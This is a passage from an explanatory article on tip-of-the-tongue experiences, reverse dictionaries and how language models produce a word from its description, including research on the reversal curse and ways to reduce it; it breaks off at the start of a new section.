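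In one experiment from *Tip-of-the-Tongue and Feeling-of-Knowing Experiences Enhance Metacognitive Sensitivity* (Pournaghdali, Schwartz and Soto, 2025), 70 students tried to name famous faces. When a student failed, the researchers asked whether they had a tip-of-the-tongue experience and whether they had a feeling of knowing. They then offered a surname that was right half the time, and the student accepted or rejected it and rated their confidence. Confidence was a better guide to whether the decision was right when the student had reported either feeling, but it was still of some use when they had reported neither.

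These tests offer people real names and answers, but a chatbot may offer an invented word. Brown and McNeill considered, but didn't test, what would happen if an experimenter read out *sekrant* to someone searching for *sextant*. If the person's memory holds only the first and last letters, *sekrant* fits as well as the real word, and the person should accept it. If it also holds the middle letters, but too faintly to recall, the person should reject it. Brown and McNeill leaned towards the second explanation because their students sometimes recalled the whole word without help, which they couldn't have done if the middle letters were missing from memory.

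Their own test of recognition was also lenient. They read out one word and asked whether it was the right one, so the result depended partly on how readily each student said yes. Most researchers today make people choose between the target and at least one wrong answer, as Cleary and Schwartz explain. Chatbot users who receive a single word are in the same position as the students of 1966. A user who half remembers a word will probably reject most wrong ones, but may accept an invented word with the right first letter and length.

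### Sure of an answer that doesn't exist

A person can also have a tip-of-the-tongue state when there is nothing to remember. *Illusory Tip-of-the-Tongue States* (Bennett Schwartz, 1998) describes two experiments that produced such states. In one, people looked at pictures of fictional animals, only some of which had names. When Schwartz later asked for the names, some people reported that the name of an unnamed animal was on the tip of their tongue.

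In the other experiment, Schwartz mixed questions that have no correct answer into a general knowledge test. Each of the 31 participants reported at least one tip-of-the-tongue state for these questions. *Do We Know What We Know?*, a later student project by Hagood, Pierre and Fulton, reused twenty of them and gives examples such as the name of the planet Mercury's moon. Mercury has no moon, so the question rests on a false premise, as does a request for a word that doesn't exist.

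Schwartz's result shows that nearly anyone can have an illusory state, but not how often people have them. If each of the 31 people answered twenty unanswerable questions and had just one illusory state, the rate would be 31 in 620 answers, or 5%. The true rate could be 5% or higher.

Even so, a rough calculation gives some idea of what the feeling is worth. Suppose a person hears equal numbers of questions with and without an answer. Suppose also that they have a tip-of-the-tongue state on 13% of those with an answer, as in Brown and McNeill's experiment, and on 5% of the others. Then the share of their states that concern a real answer is

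0.13 / (0.13 + 0.05) ≈ 0.72

So 28% of the states would be illusory even at the lowest rate that fits Schwartz's result. If the rate for unanswerable questions were also 13%, the feeling would not indicate whether an answer exists. The two rates come from different questions and people, so the calculation only shows how much the result depends on the missing number.

There are other reasons for caution. Someone asked about Mercury's moon may be trying to recall the name of a real moon that orbits another planet, in which case the memory is real but attached to the wrong question. People may also report the state because researchers have told them to expect it, which Alan Brown suggests could explain why experiments with very different materials find such similar rates.

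Expectation seems to matter. Hagood and colleagues told some of their 99 students that 75% of earlier participants had answered most of the questions correctly, told others that 25% had, and told a control group nothing. The ratio of illusory to confirmed states was higher in the 75% group than in the control group. It was also higher in the 25% group, which the researchers hadn't predicted. They suspect that the students didn't see 25% as low.

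Illusory states count against the view that the feeling always comes from the missing word, since in these cases no such word exists. Many researchers now think that people infer that they know something from other clues, and *Image Clarity Affects Tip-of-the-Tongue Rates for Faces* (2023) calls this the current theory. Anne Cleary, who worked on both the 2023 experiments and the 2025 book, suggests that one clue may be that the question seems familiar. A person could easily get this feeling from a meaning they have often thought about, whether or not their language has a word for it.

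Schwartz's unanswerable questions tested general knowledge, so the closest test for reverse queries would use definitions of lexical gaps, such as English's lack of a word for *consuegros*. Still, these results suggest that a person's certainty that a word exists is weak evidence that it does. A chatbot user who writes "I know there's a word for this" may be right, but a model that treats the statement as proof will search for a word that may not exist.

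### What people write when they search

People who can't remember something often describe it to others online. Jaime Arguello and colleagues studied such requests for films, and *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) summarises their findings. Besides the plot and characters, people describe when and where they saw the film, perhaps with their father in the 1990s, and what they have already searched for. They often hedge with "I think" or "maybe".

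These requests are long. Those in *WhatsThatBook*, a collection of 14,441 requests for books paired with the answers, average 156 words, while queries in standard search tests average between 7 and 20. The requests also contain false memories. If someone remembers Tom Hanks in a film that actually starred Bill Paxton, a search engine that matches words will rank that film lower. In a collection of 1.28 million questions about half-remembered items, only 47% had an identified answer.

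The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search systems on shared data, has a track for such queries. The track started with films, then added landmarks and celebrities, and later other subjects. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used the 2025 test queries as people had written them, the right item was among the first thousand results only 49% of the time. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right item always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.11, about the same as if the right item always came ninth.

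They then had a small language model rewrite each query as a short list of keywords before the search. They report that this improved the share of items found by about 21% and the mean reciprocal rank by about 30%. They instructed the model to delete phrases such as "I think it was" and never to guess at a name that the user hadn't given or clearly implied. Deleting the hedges helps a keyword search, but it also removes the user's warning about which details may be false. A chatbot answering a reverse query could use that warning to decide which part of a description to doubt.

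Nearly all of this research concerns films, books, places and people, so it can only suggest what queries about words look like. Someone describing a half-remembered film has usually seen it, and a catalogue can confirm that it exists, whereas someone looking for a word may never have come across one with the meaning they have in mind. They also have fewer details to give, since few people remember where they were when they last read *sextant*. However, Alan Brown points out that a speaker who can't recall *acrimonious* can say *caustic* instead, while a name like Thomas Jefferson has no synonym.

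## How well do machines name a described concept?

Computer scientists test programs much as Brown and McNeill tested students, by supplying a definition and checking for the right word. The first programs were reverse dictionaries, which rank the words in a fixed list. Language models, which write their answers piece by piece, name common words far more accurately than these programs. But researchers usually score only whether the answer is the expected word, so an invented word counts the same as any other wrong answer.

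### How a reverse dictionary ranks its words

The system that Hill and colleagues built is a good example of the classic method. Every word in its vocabulary has an embedding, a list of 500 numbers that software had computed from about eight billion words of text. Given a description, the system takes three steps:

1. It converts the description into another list of 500 numbers.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between that list and every word's embedding.
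3. It sorts the vocabulary by similarity and returns the words at the top.

Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that "the plastic tip of a shoelace" becomes (3, 4) and that the vocabulary has only three words: *aglet* at (4, 3), *shoelace* at (5, 0) and *giraffe* at (4, −3). To get the cosine similarity, multiply the matching numbers, add the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors. All these vectors have length 5, so:

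- *aglet*: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96
- *shoelace*: (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / 25 = 0.60
- *giraffe*: (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / 25 = 0

The system returns *aglet* first. With *aglet* missing from the vocabulary it would return *shoelace* first, because some word always has the highest similarity.

The first step, converting the definition into a vector, is the hard one. Hill and colleagues trained their system on about 900,000 word-definition pairs from five dictionaries and a simplified version of Wikipedia. Training adjusts the conversion so that each definition's vector is close to the embedding of the word it defines. They tried a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in order, and a simpler model that adds up one vector per word. The simpler model did about as well, even though it can't distinguish "a dog that chases a cat" from "a cat that chases a dog".

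Both could make connections that aren't in any single definition. For "a native of a cold country", the network's first five words were *eskimo*, *scandinavian*, *arctic*, *indian* and *siberian*, although the training definitions of *eskimo* and *scandinavian* don't mention cold. The commercial site OneLook returned *country*, *citizen*, *foreign*, *naturalize* and *cisco*.

Words with several meanings are difficult because a single vector for *bank* has to cover both money and rivers. *Using Multi-Sense Vector Embeddings for Reverse Dictionaries* (2019) tests giving each word in a query a separate vector for each sense.

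### Scoring a ranked list

Each test description has a target, the word it was written to describe. Accuracy at 10 is the share of descriptions whose target is among the first ten words returned. Accuracy at 1 and at 100 work the same way. The median rank is the middle value of the targets' positions in the returned lists, sorted in order.

Suppose a system gets five descriptions and the targets come 1st, 3rd, 8th, 40th and 600th:

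| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 1 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy at 10 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy at 100 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Median rank | middle of 1, 3, 8, 40, 600 | 8 |

One bad miss would raise the average rank to about 130, which is why researchers prefer the median. In papers that use Hill and colleagues' test sets, ranks start at 0, so a median rank of 2 means third place.

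Accuracy at 10 suits users who will recognise the word in a list, but accuracy at 1 matters more for those who have never seen it before.

### Definitions and users' own words

Hill and colleagues made three test sets. Two contain 500 definitions each from WordNet, a large database of English words. The system had trained on the first set, but the researchers kept the words in the second out of its training data. The third set has 200 descriptions written by native speakers. OneLook put the target in its first ten words for 89% of the definitions in the first set, which were also in its own database, but for only 38% of the descriptions. The best recurrent network also scored 38% on the descriptions.

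The definitions and descriptions in that comparison are for different words, so it mixes the effect of the phrasing with the effect of the word. Thorat and Choudhari (2016), in *Implementing a Reverse Dictionary, based on word definitions, using a Node-Graph Architecture*, used the same 179 words for both. They asked 25 people what they would type if they had forgotten a word but remembered the concept. For *church*, someone wrote "Place to meet god", and for *attractive*, "Something that is catchy". The researchers then took the Macmillan Dictionary's definitions of the same words and tested both sets on OneLook.

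OneLook returned nothing for 72 of the definitions and 18 of the users' phrases. Thorat and Choudhari left these cases out of their scores, but the last two columns of the table include them as failures.

| OneLook's accuracy | Definitions | Users' phrases | Definitions, blanks as failures | Users' phrases, blanks as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 1 | .19 | .04 | .11 | .04 |
| At 10 | .41 | .21 | .25 | .19 |
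| At 100 | .65 | .40 | .39 | .36 |

With the blanks included, most of the difference at 100 disappears. But the difference is real, because it also appears in Thorat and Choudhari's own program, which ranks every word in its list. The program links each word to the words whose definitions contain it, and ranks words higher the fewer links they are from the query. For "Son of my parents", it ranked *brother* in the top ten. On a list of about 3,000 words, its accuracy at 1, 10 and 100 was .25, .55 and .84 for definitions and .10, .23 and .53 for users' phrases. Accuracy may be lower for users' phrases because people leave out properties that a dictionary would mention, as nearly all of Sierra's students did with the shape of a lemon.

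In *Multi-channel Reverse Dictionary Model*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2019) describe a program that predicts features of the target word as well as its meaning. From "a road where cars go very quickly without stopping", a person might guess that the word is a noun and contains *way*, which helps to find *expressway*. The program similarly predicts the word's category, parts and basic units of meaning, and adds these scores to the usual similarity score. On the 200 descriptions, it scored .32/.64/.88, with a median rank of about 2. A newer version of OneLook scored .33/.54/.76, with a median rank of 5.5.

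Zhang and colleagues also show that testing a system on definitions it was trained on can greatly overstate its ability. One earlier system ranked the target word first for 92% of those definitions but for only 1% of the 200 descriptions.

Giving their program the target's first letter raised its accuracy at 1 on the descriptions from .32 to .62, and giving it the word's length instead raised accuracy to .55. People in a tip-of-the-tongue state sometimes have this kind of information, so a user who remembers that the word starts with an *s* should say so, even though the letter may be wrong.

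Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Hill and colleagues report that one of their networks ranked the target word in its top ten for 43% of unfamiliar definitions. When Zhang and colleagues ran a network of the same type on the same test, they got 15%.

In the reverse dictionary track of *Semeval-2022 Task 1* (2022), a competition also known as CODWOE, entrants received a definition and had to reproduce the numbers in the word's embedding instead of finding the word. This tests the first of the three steps above. A program's output can be quite close to the right numbers but even closer to those of another word.

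### How language models do

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave the task to 15 open models. Each prompt had up to 48 example descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. The researchers counted whatever the model wrote before the next line break as its answer. Most of the descriptions came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 named objects, and the researchers accepted the target word or any synonym listed there.

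Meta's LLaMA2-13B named 78.3% of the described concepts correctly when given 24 examples, and 57.2% when given an ordinary request with no examples. The examples mainly show the model what kind of answer to give, and it follows them closely. When the researchers paired the example descriptions with the wrong words, accuracy dropped to 0.1%.

The same model scored 73.6% on Hill and colleagues' descriptions but only 40.8% on all 117,659 words in WordNet. The models did poorly on rare words and on very common ones such as *make* and *take*, which have many senses. So a high score on everyday objects is little evidence of how well a model can name the obscure words that people are most likely to ask a chatbot for.

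Larger models do better. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found that LLaMA3-70B scored 79.5% on THINGS with one example and 89.5% with 24. They also labelled one description with an arbitrary letter or word, then asked the model about that same description. With no other examples, the model repeated the false label, but as they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the real word.

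Almeman and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *GEAR*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for a ranked list of terms. Its first term was right for 72.5% of Hill and colleagues' descriptions, but for at most 33.4% of the WordNet definitions that they had kept out of training. OneLook had done better on definitions than on descriptions. The 200 descriptions are all for common words, while the WordNet words are a random selection, so the reversal doesn't show that language models do better with informal wording. Nobody seems to have repeated the 179-word comparison with a recent model.

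The 200 descriptions allow a rough comparison across generations of models. The RoBERTa system in the table is from 2020, and Yan and colleagues trained it specifically for this task.

| System | How it answers | Target first |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, as run by Zhang and colleagues | Ranks a list | 14% |
| Multi-channel model, Zhang and colleagues | Ranks a list | 32% |
| OneLook, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | Ranks a list | 33% |
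| RoBERTa, Yan and colleagues | Ranks a list | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Almeman and Espinosa-Anke | Writes freely | 72.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B, Xu and colleagues | Writes freely | 73.6% |

*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) has the newest results, though for a related task. Its authors wrote Dutch puzzles with three clues to a single word. For example, a football coach, an egg liqueur and a lawyer all lead to *advocaat*. Each clue describes a different sense, so this isn't quite a reverse query, but the solver still has to get from meanings to a word without a list of options. On 200 puzzles, native speakers averaged 54.0%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored 59.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% when it could reason at length before answering and 69.9% when it couldn't. The best open-weight model tested scored 39.3%.

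Scores drop sharply when the words are rare in the training data. Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026), in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, gave 12 open models the meanings of words from the dialect of Mainz, Germany, and asked for the words, such as *Schimmes* for hunger. The best model got 1.51% right, or about 28 of 1,851. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish wrong answers that were real dialect words from those that only looked like dialect.

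### Adding a word list to a language model

A fixed list excludes invented words such as *cordicule*, but also real words that its compilers missed and a language model might supply.

Almeman and Espinosa-Anke combined the two approaches. They had GPT-4o-mini suggest about five terms, averaged the terms' embeddings, and looked for the nearest entries in a list of real terms. Accuracy at 1 rose from 72.5% to 92.5% on the descriptions and from 33.4% to 70.0% on the unfamiliar definitions.

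Part of the gain comes from words that the model hadn't suggested. On its own, GPT-4o-mini included the target among its first five terms for 83.0% of the descriptions. The combined method ranked the target first for 92.5%, so the list supplied a word missing from the model's five for at least roughly one description in ten. A near miss, or even an invented word built from sensible parts, can still point to the right area of the list.

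Naming a concept is easier when someone else has already chosen the possible words, and how much easier depends on the list. Van Noord and Voors ran an ordinary keyword search over the Wikipedia descriptions from which they had made their clues. It found 69.0% of the answers when choosing from 2,087 candidate words, and 85.5% when choosing from only the 200 answers. They say this isn't a fair comparison with the language models, which saw neither the candidates nor the Wikipedia text.

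A word list also doesn't help when no word fits the description. The combined method would still return the nearest entry. Instead of an invented word, the user would get a real word that doesn't fit, which they could at least look up.

### What happens to wrong answers, blanks and synonyms

The usual score for a language model is the share of its answers that match the target word or a listed synonym. This score gives only an upper limit on how often the model invents words. LLaMA3-70B missed 10.5% of the THINGS descriptions, so at most 10.5% of its answers were invented words, and the true figure may be close to zero.

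Van Noord and Voors sorted the wrong answers by hand for a few of their solvers. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 28 answers that didn't match the key. Three were acceptable, seven were blank, sixteen fitted only one or two of the clues, and two were the wrong form of the right word. None was completely wrong. But the researchers had no category for words that don't exist, so they would have put an invented Dutch compound that suited one clue in the same group as a real word that did.

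Their analysis also shows what the score does to people who decline to guess. The best human solver had 79 answers marked wrong at first, and 47 of those were blanks, left because nothing that came to mind seemed good enough. GPT-5.6 Sol's seven blanks came from running out of room to reason. Here is the same test scored in two ways:

| | Right, of all 200 puzzles | Right, of answers given |
|---|---|---|
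| Best human solver | 61% (122) | 80% (122 of 153) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same run | 87.5% (175) | 91% (175 of 193) |

The person probably skipped the harder puzzles, so the second column slightly overstates their ability. Still, more than half of the gap disappears when blanks don't count as errors. A model trained to score well in the first column learns never to leave a blank, as Kalai and colleagues point out about tests in general.

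Leaving blanks out of the score has the opposite fault, because a system that rarely answers could get an excellent score on the few definitions it does answer. Hill and colleagues found that the reverse dictionary at Dictionary.com returned nothing for over 96% of their definitions.

Good answers can also count as wrong. Hill and colleagues give each description one target word and no synonyms, but Thorat and Choudhari acknowledge that several words can fit the same phrase. Some newer test sets allow for this. Xia and colleagues list the acceptable answers for each definition. In 3D-EX, a collection of dictionaries that Almeman and Espinosa-Anke also used, several terms can count as correct for one definition. For "An arsonist", the correct answers are *arsonite*, *torchman* and *incendiary*, but *firebug*, which many English speakers would think of first, is not listed.

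A test that accepts only one answer can mark acceptable words wrong, and how often this happens depends on the clues. Van Noord and Voors chose clues that only one word would fit, then checked 532 of the most frequent wrong answers and found just three that deserved credit. Ordinary descriptions can fit several words, so a model that answers *reek* when the expected answer is *stench* is marked wrong, although the user may have been happy with it.

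### Have the models seen the test already?

Hill and colleagues could keep words out of their system's training data. Nobody can do that afterwards for a language model trained on a large part of the web, where WordNet is freely available and Hill and colleagues' 200 descriptions have been available for years. GPT-4o-mini scored about the same on the two WordNet sets (30.4% and 33.4%), as one would expect if the distinction between them did not apply to it.

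Having seen a definition doesn't guarantee that a model can produce the word, since LLaMA2-13B scored only 40.8% on WordNet. But prior exposure could still raise a score by an unknown amount. Xia and colleagues avoided this problem by paraphrasing every definition they used. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, used new descriptions of 200 objects and kept the WordNet definitions only for comparison. But language models wrote the new descriptions, so they may sound less like a puzzled user than the phrases Thorat and Choudhari collected.

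### Descriptions that have no word

None of the test sets described here includes a meaning for which no word exists, because researchers start with a list of words and then find or write a description of each. Hill and colleagues also sent back any description that their checkers couldn't solve. This approach tests naming fairly, but it leaves out the queries for which a model should say that it knows of no word.

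The standard scores can't show how often a model invents a word to fill a lexical gap, though a specialised test that does may exist. Researchers could build one by starting from meanings. The Universal Knowledge Core already records which languages lack a word for about 200 kinship concepts, and a test could mix those gaps with concepts that do have names. It would need a new scoring rule, since "English has no single word for that" would be right for some items and wrong for others, and a good descriptive phrase should earn some credit in both cases.

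It would also need a rule for deciding which words exist. 3D-EX includes entries from Urban Dictionary, where anyone can submit a term. One of its definitions describes something so awesome that only putting it between two slices of bread could improve it, and the expected answer is *ass kicking sandwitch*. A reply that English has no established term for this would score zero.

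## Why is description to name harder than name to description?

A language model that can define a word may still fail to produce the word from its definition. The best-studied cause of such failures is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" from its training text often can't give A when asked about B. Most of the experiments concern people and facts, but it is reasonable to infer that the curse also affects vocabulary, because it seems to come from word order in the training text, and dictionaries nearly always print the word before its meaning.

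### The invented celebrities

For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) needed facts that were not in any model's training data, so they used GPT-4 to invent celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*. In the training sentences, the name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

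The researchers wrote 30 paraphrases of each sentence and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, meaning they continued its training on this text. They then tested the first two groups with wordings the model hadn't seen.

| Order in training | Correct descriptions, given the name | Correct names, given the description |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

In these experiments, difficulty depended on the order of the training text, not on the direction itself. The model did well when the question followed that order and failed almost completely when it didn't. After training on text that put the name first, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the same set when given a description. Larger models did no better, and neither did models trained on a much larger set of celebrities. But models could easily reverse the sentence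 when it was in the prompt.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It named a parent for 79% of their questions about 1,000 celebrities, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parents it had just named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even when one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. This test is less controlled, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4 had read, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. Llama-1 models without such training showed the same pattern.

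### Why the order of the text matters

A model trained from left to right learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training on the sentence "An aglet is the plastic tip of a shoelace" makes the description more probable after *aglet*, but doesn't comparably raise the probability of *aglet* after the description, because the model has to predict *aglet* before the description appears.

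Probability theory does connect the two directions:

P(word | description) = P(description | word) × P(word) / P(description)

Anyone who knew the three quantities on the right could calculate the one on the left, but ordinary training doesn't make a model do this calculation when it predicts the next token.

Ma, Huang and colleagues proved a version of this for a very simple one-layer model in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026). The model's weights form a table of how strongly each input supports each possible output. Training on sentences like "Alice's husband is Bob" fills in the part that leads from wives to husbands. In the part that leads from husbands to wives, every wife ends up with the same score, so the model can only guess. This matches the finding that the right celebrity was no more probable than a random one.

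Models can fail on questions that reverse the order of their training text even when they have learned inverse relations, such as *father* and *son*. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested the two abilities separately by training small models from scratch on invented families. Suppose the text contains only "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but the answer still comes after A, as it did in the text. "Who is the father of B?" uses the original relation but reverses the order. With suitable training, the models got over 95% of the first kind right, but they did far worse on questions that reversed the order.

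If a model has seen a word mainly in dictionary entries, it should therefore be better at defining the word than at producing it from a description. Other texts put the description first, such as lists of crossword answers and sentences like "The plastic tip of a shoelace is called an aglet". *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) suggests that the web probably contains the most common facts in both orders, which may be why the curse went unnoticed for so long. Its example of a fact that capable models can't reverse is a line from a song, since people nearly always quote lyrics in the same order. Common words probably appear both before and after their descriptions, while obscure ones may appear in little besides dictionary entries.

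### What newer models can recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on real facts. It examines whether a model that answers wrongly lacks the fact (an empty shelf) or has it but can't retrieve it (a lost key).

They started with 10,000 Wikipedia summaries and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find names, dates and other details that were hard to guess but had only one correct value in context. For each fact, Gemini wrote a direct question, whose answer appears in the article after the details given in the question, and a reverse question, whose answer appears before them. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money mentions the band before its bassist, Bobby Paterson, so the direct question is who the bassist was, and the reverse question is which band Paterson formed with three former members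 of Friends Again. If a model learned a word from a dictionary, where the word comes before its definition, a request for that word is also a reverse question.

The researchers dropped a fact if a web search found several answers to any of its questions, or if one question of the pair was trivial. They also read 237 facts on which the strongest models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43. That left 2,150 facts with clear, unique answers.

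To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article up to the missing detail and had it fill in the rest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. The researchers then asked about the stored facts without the article. They worded each question two ways and asked each version eight times, and the model had to be right more than half the time on both.

Without thinking first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Of the 13 models, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5's nine-point gap is far smaller than the gap for invented celebrities, as expected if many of these facts appear on the web in both orders.

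The gap remained when Calderon and colleagues included the facts that had failed the storage check, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people. The first result matters because the storage check tests for the same detail as the direct question, so leaving out the facts that failed it could have biased the comparison.

Calderon and colleagues then offered four possible answers to each question. With these options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. They conclude that the models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

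An earlier experiment suggests a different reading. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities, then asked for the name matching each description, with and without answer options. Random guessing would score 25% in the last column.

| Order in training | Gave the right name without options | Picked the right name from four |
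|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The second row is odd because these models could produce the name unaided but couldn't pick it out of a list. Lin and colleagues argue that models start from the names in a question and recall what they know about each. When four of the models had to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually began with a name. After name-first training, a model can recall each option's description and compare it with the question, but after description-first training it recalls nothing useful from the names.

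Multiple choice may therefore let the model check each of the four names against the description instead of having to produce the name from the description. Success shows that the model has stored the fact, as Calderon and colleagues say, but the model may have stored it only in the direction from name to description.

Rare facts were also harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the stored facts, it recalled 84.6% and 63.3%, respectively. If words behave like facts, a model may often have stored an obscure word and still not produce it.

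### Thinking before answering

Letting GPT-5 think before answering raised its recall by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap from nine points to two. Among the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall without it, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. Thinking therefore seems mainly to help a model recall facts it has already stored. It didn't narrow the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash or the Gemma 3 models. The Gemma models weren't specially trained to think, and step-by-step reasoning made their answers less consistent.

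In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented celebrities and then trained it, with rewards for correct answers, to reason about what it had learned. In one example, the model had to name a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect, then that Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards, and went through many other people before it reached the diver. Each time, it went from a name to a description, the direction it had learned.

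This worked much better than fine-tuning alone, which failed even with 16 attempts per question. It still did much worse than giving the model all the sentences in its prompt, and a single attempt seldom succeeded. The model sometimes recalled a description incorrectly, and it could check only the names it had generated. Chaudhry and colleagues had made generating them easier by training the model to produce random names from the set of only 120. A language has far more words, although a description such as "the plastic tip of a shoelace" quickly narrows the choice.

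Software can also supply the candidates. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) does this with family relations, where a model can name a child's parents and is asked for the child of a given parent. Scoring every child on a fixed list by how well the parent fits the child gives more accurate answers than scoring how well the child fits the parent. A reverse dictionary could similarly score each word on its list by how probable the word makes the user's description.

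### Changing the training

The most direct remedy is to include both orders in the training text. When Zhu and colleagues trained models on both "chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef", the models became almost equally accurate in the two directions. The benefit doesn't spread far, though. Chaudhry and colleagues tested a model whose training text included statements derived from the original facts, among them reversals. On a second set of facts without such additions, it did no better than a model with ordinary training. This limitation may be manageable for vocabulary, because a developer could reverse every entry in a dictionary.

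Another remedy is masking, which hides part of a sentence and trains the model to restore it. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tests masking on models that see the text on both sides of the gap, and on left-to-right models that read a masked copy of each sentence before the full one. Many of the training facts appeared in both orders, but the test facts appeared in only one.

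| Test facts | Model sees both sides | Left-to-right model with masked copy | First item never masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense nouns | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary left-to-right training scored near zero on all of them. The last column shows that masking helps only if it sometimes hides the item that comes first, because the reverse question asks for that item. In a dictionary entry, masking would have to hide the headword. Masking helped least with the nonsense nouns (in sentences like "femp are more dangerous than glon"), which are the closest of these to vocabulary.

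Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the internal states of the models that had learned to reverse facts. If a model used one record for both directions, its states for a fact and its reverse should be similar, but they were far apart. In the left-to-right model, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish the shift between a fact and its reverse from the shift between a fact and an unrelated one. The researchers conclude that masking adds a second entry for the reversed fact, as a bilingual dictionary lists each pair of words in both halves. Their classifier could detect only linear patterns, so it may have missed a more complicated connection.

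Ma and colleagues added seemingly uninformative sentences, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data. Without seeing any reversed facts, a model with a billion parameters then answered up to 50% of reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none before. In their one-layer model, these sentences strengthen the link from each name to itself. Training tends towards the simplest table of weights that fits the data, and with those links, the simplest table also has the correct links from husbands back to wives.

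A bigger change is to give up left-to-right training. Masked diffusion models produce text by filling in blanks in any order, and they suffer less from the curse. The reason isn't obvious, because restoring the blank in "___ is B" is a different task from restoring it in "B is ___". Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, show that in a one-layer model the support that B gives to A is a product:

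support = attention to B × strength of the link from B to A

Only the attention depends on B's position. Training on the first sentence strengthens a link that the model can also use for the second. Larger diffusion models show signs of the same mechanism, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses in which some reversal failures remain.

### Many right definitions, one right word

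Reverse queries about words are also harder, regardless of the order of the training text, because a definition can be worded correctly in many ways, while a name has to be one exact string. Suppose a model gives a probability of 2% to each of 40 acceptable definitions of *aglet*. It will define the word correctly 80% of the time. If it also gives *aglet* a probability of 2% after the definition, it will produce the right name 2% of the time. Accepting synonyms usually adds little to that figure, because few words have anywhere near 40 of them.

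Small errors also matter more in a name than in a description. "A small part of a shoelace" is a poor definition of *aglet*, but it still helps a reader. A name with one wrong piece is a different word or no word at all, though Xia and colleagues' models could sometimes correct a failure when given the word's first letter.

Strict scoring can hide this advantage of definitions. Berglund and colleagues required an exact match. Even when the question followed the training order, GPT-3 got only 50.0% of descriptions right, compared with 96.7% of names. They attributed the lower score on descriptions partly to the scoring. Lin and colleagues measured how much of the right answer appeared in the reply, and their models scored 92–97% on descriptions and 85–94% on names. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough.

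The number of acceptable answers can't explain GPT-5's nine-point gap, because Calderon and colleagues' questions had one short answer in both directions. A test that compared defining words with finding words from their definitions would combine the effect of the number of acceptable answers with the reversal curse, and would need a way to separate the two.

Words also differ from invented celebrities in ways that should weaken the curse. Someone who has forgotten *lawnmower* could work it out from its parts, but nothing about the name Daphne Barrington suggests a film director. Common words also appear in ordinary sentences, where the preceding text often hints at their meaning, so a model can learn to produce them from context. The curse should therefore matter most for rare words whose form gives no clue to their meaning, such as *aglet*. LLaMA2-13B's low score on WordNet fits this, but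 testing it would require the model's own definitions of the same words.

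## When a model gives the wrong word, does it have the right one?

A model that gives the wrong word for a meaning may never have learned the right one, or it may have learned the word but failed to produce it. Xia and colleagues collected words that models repeatedly failed to name from a definition, then tested the models on those words in other ways. In English, the models could usually pick the missing word from a list and define it, and they could often produce it when given its first letter.

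### Twenty-one attempts at a word

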